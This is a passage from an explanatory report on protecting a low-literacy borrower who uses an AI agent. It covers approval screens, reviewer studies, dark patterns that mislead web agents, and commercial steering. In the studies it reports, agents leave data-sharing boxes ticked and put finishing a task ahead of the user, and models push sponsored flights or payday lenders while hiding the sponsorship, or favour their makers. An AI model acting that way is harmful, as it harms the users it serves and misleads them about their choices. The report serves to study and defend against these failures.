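| What it adds | – | Exact details of the action | User's instruction and every earlier step | No new facts, but states the consequence and links the evidence |
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
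| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals, 22.5 of 30.8 percentage points, came from giving reviewers more information. The other 8.3 points are the difference between the full log and the ledger, which arranged the same facts differently. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's advantage was 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be no better than the log. The differences in comprehension and legitimate approvals were also uncertain.

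Even with the ledger, reviewers approved almost one violating request in four. The ledger did not reduce approvals of violations that depended on a chain of steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain. The trader might need two: "I made this file from your application to Lender A. That application has your contacts in it."

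### Why both approval rates matter

Researchers need both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate to tell whether an interface helps people distinguish good requests from bad ones or only makes them more suspicious. If an interface were so alarming that people refused everything, its unsafe approval rate would be zero, but nobody could use the agent. A reviewer who approved everything would have a perfect legitimate approval rate while offering no protection.

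Combining the rates into a single accuracy score can mislead because the score depends on how common violations are. In the study, half of the requests were violations, and accuracy rose from 68.3% with the short description to 80.8% with the ledger. If only one request in fifty were a violation and reviewers behaved the same way, the ledger would lower accuracy from 90.7% to 85.6%. Reviewers would refuse about nine more harmless requests for each additional violation they stopped. They would probably also become less alert through habituation.

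Nine unnecessary refusals may be a fair price for stopping one ruinous loan, but not for stopping one mistaken bus ticket. The earlier formula for the value of a prompt can weigh the two. Its example of a user who catches 45% of wrong actions and refuses 8.3% of good ones matches the short description in this study. With the ledger, those figures become 75.8% and 14.2%. Since decisions took about twice as long, suppose that the cost of the user's attention doubles too, from 0.5 to 1. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the value of a prompt is:

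| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 500 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | −1.2 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Ledger | −2.3 | 3.8 | 72.1 |

With these numbers, the ledger is better when the possible loss exceeds about 270, so the fuller display, like the comprehension test, should be used for consequential actions.

### How large a study would need to be

Suppose the true unsafe approval rates are 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the ledger, as in the study. Researchers commonly want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The number of decisions on violating requests that they need for each interface is roughly:

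n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.403 / 0.083², or about 460 decisions per interface. The study had 120 per interface, so it had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, but each reviewer made six of them, and someone who overlooks one violation is probably more likely to overlook the next. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, which describes a trial of therapy for anxious children, uses a standard correction for repeated measurements. It multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of measurements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With six decisions per person, the requirement grows quickly:

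| Correlation (ρ) | Multiply by | Decisions per interface | People per interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 690 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1,150 | 192 |

The study had 20 people per interface. A larger study would also need more scenarios, because results from a few scenarios might not apply to others.

The evidence for a difference between the short description and the ledger is much stronger. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the drop from 55.0% to 24.2% is more than three times its standard error. Designers therefore have good reason to show reviewers the instruction, the exact action and its history, but weaker evidence for arranging them as the ledger does.

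### Faster checking and false confidence

A display can make checking easier without making people much better at it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people used the agent's existing display, a long account of its steps with screenshots. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In a task comparing aquarium ticket prices, the agent guessed the child's price for six participants, and only three of them noticed.

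The second study compared shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the evidence and compared this new display with the original. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

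With so few participants, the size of that increase is very uncertain. One plausible cause is the green check marks beside the requirements. The researchers added a check mark whenever the agent itself reported success, so some of the marks were wrong. An approval screen should not display a check mark based only on the agent's report.

*HANSEL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study where people checked a web agent's answers with or without highlighted copies of the pages it had used. Those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the highlighted pages and 168 without them. Average confidence was higher with the highlighted pages, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82, but accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 82.1%, which was not statistically significant. One participant whose first language was not English said the highlights saved time on reading and translation, so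 they may help people who read slowly.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document: passages from the document and explanations written by a language model. Both made checking more efficient, but the passages made people rely less on the AI, while the explanations made them rely on it more. The trader's assistant should therefore be able to show the lender's actual term alongside its own explanation, although the original wording helps only if the trader can follow it.

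### What a user who cannot read can check

A link to the evidence doesn't help someone who cannot read it. None of the studies of approval and checking in this section selected participants for low literacy, so any design for the trader has to be inferred from them and from research on simpler phone services.

Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, asked 58 people in Bangalore who could read little or nothing to complete a mobile banking transaction. Nobody succeeded with a text interface. With a spoken dialogue, 72% did, and with a graphical interface everyone did, although they took longer and needed more help. Completing a transaction doesn't prove that someone could have caught a wrong one. The researchers suggest combining spoken input with graphical output, and note that many people who can't read words can read digits.

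Indian banking offers a precedent for confirmation that doesn't depend on what the intermediary says. The National Payments Corporation of India's *Micro-ATM Standards* (2013) covers portable devices that local agents use to provide basic banking. The agent enters the amount, the device displays the details, and the customer confirms with a fingerprint. The device must also print a receipt and be able to confirm the transaction by voice. But before the customer confirms, the standard requires only the display, and a spoken message afterward comes too late to prevent a mistake.

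The trader should hear the consequence before she decides, and the facts should come from records that the assistant did not write. Separate software could take the recipient from the outgoing request and the contacts from the application file. It would then insert them into the prepared translations:

> "You said, 'Don't give anyone my contacts.' This application goes to Lender B. It has 312 names and phone numbers in it. If you say yes, Lender B gets them all."

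The software can play the first quotation in her own recorded voice and display the number in large digits. If she doubts the claim about her contacts, she can ask to hear some of the names, and she will recognize her sister and her suppliers even though she can't inspect a data file. For her, a claim is checkable only if she can compare it with something she already knows or can learn from another source.

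The lender could be that source for the loan amounts. Before the borrower accepts, the lender's own system could call her and state what she will receive and repay, so that she can compare those two figures with the ones on her screen. The call must reach her without passing through the assistant, because if the assistant reads out both versions, a match proves little. Even when the call is independent, a match shows only that the figures are correct, not that the loan is a good deal.

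The software should also report what it can't determine. If it can't determine whether the file contains her contacts, it should tell her and hold the application. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to the reviewer with a description of the missing evidence. That makes sense for someone who can investigate, but the trader usually can't.

The user will have to take some things on trust, including the software that keeps the records. That software needs an outside check, as does the grading of her answers. It should also save what she heard and the evidence, so that someone she trusts can examine both before she accepts.

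Hossain and colleagues propose giving reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether they notice. A trial of the spoken version should do the same with people who read little. It should keep faulty summaries rare, as they are in ordinary use, and report the approval rates for both faulty and accurate summaries.

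## Dealing with websites designed to mislead

An approval screen may accurately show what the assistant is about to submit, but the website may already have influenced the assistant's choices. Lender A earns more if the trader buys insurance with her loan and hands over her contacts, and it can design its website to make both more likely. A design that misleads or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make is called a dark pattern. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks, which found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps it covered.

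### Five common dark patterns

| Dark pattern | How it works | Example on a lender's website |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected box | Doing nothing counts as agreeing | "Add payment insurance" is already ticked |
| Hidden cost | Part of the price appears late, or where few people look | The fee of 300 first appears on the last page |
| Trick question | Confusing wording leads people to choose the opposite of what they want | "Do you object to our not sharing your contacts?" |
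| Obstruction | The choice the company dislikes takes more effort | Accepting takes one tap, and refusing takes four screens |
| Forced disclosure | People must hand over data that the service doesn't need | The interest rate appears only after the user uploads her contacts |

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reserves the term "dark pattern" for designs intended to deceive or manipulate, which excludes pages that are merely confusing. But an agent can't see a designer's intentions, and a fee that is hard to find costs the user the same whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The agent should therefore respond to what a page would commit the user to, whatever the reason for its design.

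Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well these designs work on people. In the first of two large experiments, they offered American adults a data protection plan that would cost money after a free period. One group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a preselected "recommended" option and extra screens for anyone who wanted to decline, and 25.8% accepted. A third group also had to sit through timed pages about identity theft and answer a confusing question before they could decline, and 41.9% accepted.

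Only the aggressive version made people angry. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people. Mild patterns may therefore be more dangerous to the trader, since a company can use them without losing much goodwill.

The second experiment tested dark patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction increased sign-ups the most, while messages urging people to act now did not increase them. In both experiments, the price of the plan made little difference when dark patterns were present.

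### Agents that notice a trick and carry on

An agent could protect the trader by filling in the forms for her, as long as the website doesn't mislead the agent too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether six agents would be misled in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites that resembled popular shops, social networks and video services, each with a different dark pattern. Four of the agents were general language models connected to a browser: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products made for operating computers. All six had permission to abandon a task.

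All six agents avoided the patterns that rely on emotion or social pressure, such as false urgency and shaming, but seldom because they recognized the manipulation. No agent's written reasoning identified more than six of the 16 patterns, and GPT-4o got past an emotionally manipulative page by picking the first item with a reasonable price.

The agents did worse when they had to undo something. All four general models left harmful default settings in place and gave up data in the forced disclosure task. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed the preselected box that shared the user's information but left it checked. One of them reasoned that there was no need to touch the box because it was already checked. In another task, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in the basket and went to checkout anyway.

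Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents put completing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection took extra steps. They blame how developers train and score agents. In most tests, a purchase counts as a success even if the agent also accepted a subscription the user didn't want, so removing the subscription doesn't improve the agent's score. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal the cause of its behavior, but this explanation fits what the agents did.

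Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped to ask the user in several tasks where the general models failed, including the one with harmful defaults. Their makers had built in a rule to ask before sensitive actions, and the rule worked whether or not the agent recognized a trick.

### What supervisors miss

In the second part of the study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it at work. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

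| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In the forced registration task, the website misled people into thinking they had to open an account. Many accepted this because they had come to expect it from other websites. People and agents had trouble with much the same patterns, but for different reasons. People skimmed and acted out of habit, but 70% of those working alone noticed and removed an extra item in the basket.

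Tang and colleagues' table shows that results improved with oversight in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed the same in four and declined in two, although their text says oversight helped in 14. Each rate comes from only about 11 people. The figures for forced registration correspond to 4 of 10 people alone and 3 of 12 overseeing, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The improvement for bad defaults, from 4 of 12 to 8 of 10, is more convincing.

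Much of the improvement came from participants being cautious. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern, even though it left the task unfinished.

Participants noticed less of what was on the page when supervising Operator. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator selected or the one tab it opened. One participant accepted its choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realized they might be too small. The display made this worse by showing Operator's plan beside a fast-moving browser. Eight participants described switching between the two, and 13 had to guess why Operator had made a choice.

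All 22 participants were fluent in English and had attended college, and 21 had a university degree. Given Luguri and Strahilevitz's results, the trader would probably do worse, and if her assistant works by voice, she may never see the lender's page. The assistant therefore has to catch most of these tricks itself.

### Did more capable agents resist better?

In tests of 2025 models, more capable agents often did worse against dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated websites, dark patterns worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of the agents' attempts, compared with 31.0% of people's. When the researchers removed the patterns, the agents completed nearly every task, so the patterns caused the failures. Slipping items and costs into an order, however, worked on people 54.5% of the time and on the best agent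 50.0%.

Dark patterns worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest Qwen-2.5-VL model and 73.7% on the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised their success rate against it from 37.6% to 71.2%, but made little difference for OpenAI's o3.

Ersoy and colleagues found something similar with six agents on four websites. When a page had a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The agents that finished the most tasks were also the most easily misled, but a breakdown of the results gives a different picture:

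| Agent | Finished, misled | Finished, not misled | Failed, misled | Failed, not misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 13.6% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 15.9% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.3% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 66.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 17.9% | 9.9% | 67.2% |

Agent-E and WebArena were rarely misled, mainly because they rarely got far in the task. Some agents froze at a pop-up, and others failed before they reached the page meant to mislead them. Each of the six agents finished the task without being misled in only 13% to 22% of runs, so the more capable agents were about as trustworthy as the less capable ones.

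The same effect may explain part of the result for Qwen, since the smallest model reached its goal in only 11.7% of attempts, but it doesn't explain everything. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, a pop-up advertised "Air Fryer B" as about to sell out. With little time to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With more time, it closed the pop-up, later treated the advertisement as a possible sign of quality, and bought Air Fryer B.

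An agent told to buy the "best" air fryer has to decide what counts as evidence, which may be why studies disagree about how well claims of popularity work on agents. Cuvin and colleagues found them among the most effective patterns. By contrast, in *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and found that the five agents and 29 people they tested both avoided fake popularity claims more than 85% of the time. Both groups avoided preselected boxes, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. If the trader asks for "a good loan", her assistant could likewise treat a "most popular" badge as evidence.

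### Newer models and a subtler problem

The most recent evidence is more encouraging about reasoning. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces in which every task had exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with eight common sales tactics, including sponsored listings, preselected extras and prices that appeared late. Both versions had the same products and prices, and every statement was true.

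Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time with the tactics. Agents did better with newer models and longer reasoning. In the general store, with all eight tactics present and little reasoning, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, bought it 51.7% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0%.

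Li and colleagues also switched on the tactics one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol, again with little reasoning:

| Tactic | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored listings | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favors certain products | 75.0% |
| Part of the price shown late | 83.3% |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 90.0% |
| Extra steps for some choices | 95.0% |
| Signs of scarcity or popularity | 98.3% |

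Preselection and obstruction, which caused much trouble in 2025, now did fairly little harm on their own, but the order of the list did far more. With the catalog expanded to 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning found the best product 90.0% of the time in the neutral version and in none of 50 attempts with the tactics. In all 50, it chose an acceptable product from the first page and stopped looking.

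The trader's assistant could make the same mistake on a website that compares loans. If Lender A pays for the top position and its loan meets her request, the assistant may apply without ever seeing Lender B. Nothing on the page would be false, and a check of Lender A's contract would reveal nothing wrong. (The assistant's maker may also want it to favor Lender A, a problem for the next section.)

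The wording of a request can also distort the choice. Li and colleagues gave agents two preferences without ranking them, such as light weight and long battery life. The agents treated the first one mentioned as more important in 86 of 100 attempts. If the trader says she wants "a fast, cheap loan", her assistant should ask which matters more to her, because otherwise it may assume that speed does and choose Lender A.

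Li and colleagues tested marketplaces for goods and services with clear specifications, not financial services. They also left out false claims and other outright deception, which real websites may use. Recent models handled some familiar tricks much better, but these results don't show that an agent is safe on a dishonest lender's website.

### Warnings, second models and final checks

Telling an agent to beware of dark patterns is the simplest defense, but a weak one. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, adding definitions and examples to the agent's instructions made the patterns 12% less effective on average, while a second model that pointed out suspicious elements made them 28.6% less effective. Ersoy and colleagues got an average reduction of about 32% from step-by-step instructions for avoiding one specific pattern, but developers can't write such instructions for tricks nobody has seen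 yet.

An agent can recognize a deceptive question and still answer it wrongly. A website asked one of Cuvin and colleagues' agents whether it opposed "not allowing" the site to share personal information. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive and worked out that opposing "not allowing" meant allowing, but it still gave permission by answering yes.

A second model can instead have the power to block a click. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a model to look at a screenshot, the task and the agent's proposed click, and judge whether the click is legitimate, useless or deceptive. The agent may make only clicks that the model judges legitimate. During training, the model earns the following reward for a judgment with confidence γ:

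reward = γ if the judgment is right, or −α · ω · γ if it is wrong

Here ω is 1 for stopping a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one, and α adjusts the penalty for ambiguous cases. If α is 1 and every click is either legitimate or deceptive, approving is the better choice for a model with equal confidence either way only when the chance of deception is below 2 in 13, or about 15%.

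On its own, a small agent called UI-TARS fell for deception in 23.5% of tasks and completed 43.5%. With the larger of two checking models, it fell for deception in 1.5% and completed 58.0%. The smaller checking model prevented every deceptive click, but the agent completed only 35.5% of tasks. Checks like this are useful against misleading buttons, but they can't reveal that a fee is missing from the screenshot or that a cheaper loan is on another page.

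Li and colleagues had more success by checking the whole purchase. Before browsing, their agent wrote down the user's requirements and preferences, and included priorities only if the user had stated them. Before buying, it could use a tool that made it justify ending the search and look for missing or conflicting facts. On the large catalog, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases from 0% to 80.0%. Similar advice given only as instructions raised it to 13.3%.

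Most of the gain came from the check before buying, which reached 66.7% without the written requirements. In the smaller store, the full method took about 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing. The method also barely helped a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored only 4.2% on the tasks the researchers tried. This matters if the trader has a cheap phone and her assistant runs on a small model.

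### Rules for the assistant

An agent doesn't have to recognize a dark pattern to protect the user from it. It can compare what she asked for with what the website would commit her to, and deal with every difference. The evidence supports five rules:

1. Write down the request before opening any website. The record should include the user's limits and say which priorities she has not stated.
2. Undo preselected consent. The agent should clear every box that adds a cost, shares data or creates an obligation the user did not ask for, then check that the box is still clear before submitting.
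3. Treat an unrequested term as a new decision for the user. If the agent can decline the term, it should. If the website will not proceed without it, the user has to decide whether to accept.
4. Compare the final basket with the request. The agent should check every item, the full price, any repeated payments and the data it is about to send, using the last page before it commits.
5. Stop when a term cannot be found. The agent should not assume that a missing fee is zero or that an unexplained permission is harmless.

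The agent can follow the second rule without prompting the user, because leaving a box clear commits the user to nothing. It can record which boxes it cleared. But clearing a box can change the deal. If Lender A offers a lower rate to people who accept automatic debit, clearing that box may raise the repayment, so the agent has to read the total again and tell the trader about the choice.

Some details that the user didn't request are legitimate. For example, a lender has good reasons to ask for a borrower's name, identity number and account. When the agent can't tell whether a demand is reasonable, it can check whether other companies provide the same service without it. Lender B lends without using borrowers' contacts, which is good evidence that Lender A could too.

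The software running the agent should block any form that includes a charge the user hasn't approved, even if the agent considers the task complete. Developers should count a task as successful only if the agent finished it without accepting anything the user didn't want. Otherwise they will keep rewarding the behavior that Tang and colleagues observed.

### Lender A asks for the contacts

Suppose the trader has asked to borrow 10,000 and has said nothing about her contacts. Lender A's form has a pre-ticked box labeled "Faster approval with phone verification", and according to the small print below it, verification includes access to the contact list. The assistant should clear the box, because she asked only for a loan. It should also keep the phone's contacts permission off, so that a mistake on the form can't expose her contacts.

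The website then shows a warning that applications without verification "may be delayed", and a large button that turns verification back on. Refusing takes four more screens, which would discourage many people, but an agent can get through them in moments. If one of them asks whether she objects to "not sharing" her contacts, the assistant should work out what each answer would do and then check the result on the summary page, since it may have misread the question.

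If the application goes through without the contacts, the assistant still has to tell the trader about the loan itself and get her approval. If Lender A refuses to continue, contact access has become a condition of the loan, and the assistant should bring her that decision before sending anything:

> "Lender A will not lend to you unless it can copy all the names and numbers in your phone. I have not agreed to that. Lender B does not ask for them, but you wait two days for the money. Do you want Lender A, Lender B or no loan?"

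If she has already said, "Don't give anyone my contacts," the assistant shouldn't ask her to reconsider each time the website repeats its demand, because that would only pass the website's pressure on to her. The assistant should leave the application unfinished, tell her why, and let her bring up Lender A again if she wants to.

The trader may be willing to share her contacts if the lender only uses them to confirm who she is. The assistant should therefore check whether the lender may call her customers when she pays late, whether it may pass the numbers to others, and how long it keeps them. It should look in the contract, the privacy policy and the help pages, and ask the lender if the answers aren't there. If it still can't find out, it should leave the permission off and tell her, "I cannot find out who the lender may call, so I have stopped."

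## Keeping the agent from steering the user

Even if both lenders' websites are honest and every figure the trader hears is correct, her assistant still decides which loan to describe first, how much to say about each, and which drawbacks to mention. It can truthfully tell her that Lender A "pays out today" and that Lender B "makes you wait". Steering means selecting, ranking or wording options to move the user toward a choice that her stated goals do not support. A user who can't check the market is unlikely to notice it.

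Steering has at least three sources. The company that runs the agent may earn more if the user picks a particular option. The model may infer something about the user, such as her wealth, and change its advice to match. It may also have learned conversational habits, such as flattery, that sway people even when nobody profits.

### When the operator earns a commission

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favor airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an equivalent one that cost roughly half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

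In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but the models that mentioned the alternative hid its sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

The experiment closest to the trader's situation involved loans. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' work on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. A user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant that had been instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. The open-weight models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search, which would have included replies that warned against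 the lender, but a manual check suggested that such replies were rare.

A travel blogger objects in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the flight experiment only shows models following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The first point is fair, because neither experiment shows that any company steers its customers. But the trader can't see her assistant's instructions, so an assistant that follows bad ones can harm her. The second point is weaker for loans, where the extra 1,700 buys only two days.

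When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price, GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by about 80 points. Naming the sponsors was enough to influence the model's recommendations, so a limit on commission rates would have done little to protect its users.

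A model may favor its maker even when not instructed to. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents could choose which company's AI service to build into a program. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When told that the rival's service was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. The agents may have had the most information about their makers' products, but users would get the same skewed advice whether or not that was the cause.

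### How well steering works on people

In an early experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant swayed people's choice between two books. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested newer models with a catalog of more than 5,000 e-books. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take one 20% of the time.

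| | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

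Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. What the chatbot said affected these readers a lot, but list order had little effect. List order had badly misled shopping agents in Li and colleagues' marketplaces.

Playing down the other books was a better predictor of users choosing a sponsored one than praise was. The strongest predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. When the chatbot tried to persuade openly, it wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The models chose when to use these tactics, so the link may not be causal. It still suggests warning signs to look for in a loan assistant, such as a long, warm account of Lender A followed by one sentence about Lender B's delay.

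Choosing a free e-book has low stakes, and people may be more careful about taking on a debt. But Salvi and colleagues' participants were native English speakers who knew what they liked to read, whereas the trader knows much less about loans.

An agent can also steer a user by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a simulation of 40 shopping decisions in which one model questioned a simulated customer and another then chose a product. The second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions designed to favor it. The slanted questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and never to a better one. For the trader, "How soon do you need the money?" favors Lender A, and "How much can you afford to pay back?" favors Lender B. Her assistant should ask both before it compares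 the loans.

### Measuring what a commission changes

To measure the effect of a commission, an auditor can keep the customer and the product the same and change only the message. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, applied this method to simulated travel agents. A small model, told to maximize commission, wrote a message recommending a travel package. A plain template stated the package's price, commission rate and extras. A second model, playing the traveler, read each message and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase felt. A fixed rule then turned these ratings, the price and the traveler's budget into a yes or no. The effect of steering is:

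Δ = (1/n) × Σ [accepts after the commission message − accepts after the plain message]

Each acceptance counts as 1 and each refusal as 0, and the sum runs over *n* matched pairs. With 143 pairs, one traveler model's acceptance rate rose by 7.69 percentage points after the commission message, a net difference of 11 acceptances. A second traveler model's rate rose by 3.50 points, which was not statistically significant in the planned test. A follow-up with 270 pairs found a significant rise of 2.96 points.

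Liu used only small models and simulated travelers, and selected close decisions, which a message is most likely to change, so these numbers do not describe any real travel company. The plain template also had no sales language, so the difference combines the effects of the commission and ordinary salesmanship. A better comparison would have been a message from the same model when it was told to serve the traveler.

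The plain template was not neutral either. After reading it, one traveler model's average fit rating for the packages was 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other's was 0.01. People probably differ in this way too, so a company can't assume that a bare list of facts affects all its customers equally.

### What the model infers about wealth

A personal agent may know a great deal about its user from her email, calendar and bank account. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied what 13 models did with such information. They invented 32 users, one for each combination of five two-valued traits (a factorial design): finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Sixteen users are well off and 16 are in financial trouble. The other four traits are equally common in both groups, so any difference in how the models treat the groups must come from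 the users' finances.

Each user asked for a flight, a health insurance plan and a doctoral program. The agent chose from a fixed list of 200 options in each category. Users either stated no preference, asked for the cheapest option, asked for the best quality, or set a firm limit (a price for flights and insurance, full funding for doctoral programs). The researchers also varied the opening line and how much personal information the agent could see, for a total of about 325,000 runs. Nobody told the agents to take wealth into account.

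An agent gave five recommendations in each run, and the researchers calculated the gap:

gap = average price recommended to well-off users − average price recommended to users in financial trouble

Prices were fixed, so a gap could arise only from the agent's choice of options. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to well-off users in every category with reliable data. Priyanshu and colleagues report the gaps for requests for the cheapest flight for three models:

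| | Flights, all requests | Insurance per month, all requests | Flights, "cheapest" requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

The gaps in the first two columns could reflect either personalization or exploitation. People with money often pay for comfort, so an agent that suggests a direct flight to a rich user may be guessing her tastes correctly. Or it may be exploiting her by assuming that she is willing to pay because she can. When a user says only "Find me a flight", both explanations fit.

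Rich and poor users who ask for the cheapest flight want the same thing, so this request helps show whether a price gap is personalization. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to well-off users who asked for the cheapest and $128 to the others, which is hard to defend as personalization. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, but it nearly closed its flight gap once users said what they wanted. That looks more like an assumption about taste that it mostly dropped when corrected. Even so, the agents rarely told users that they had weighed price against anything else.

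The extra cost fell mainly on the well-off. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, the average agent recommended flights that cost $85 more when the user was well off and $51 less when the user was in financial trouble. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less. Wu and colleagues also found that models recommended sponsored flights 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor.

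Poorer users are at risk too. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested university recommendations and found that the universities the Mistral model suggested to "low-class" profiles had a reputation score 41% lower than those it suggested to "high-class" ones, although many top universities offer scholarships. An assistant that guesses the trader is poor could similarly leave out a bank loan she would qualify for, and she would never know she had missed it.

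### Flattery and other conversational habits

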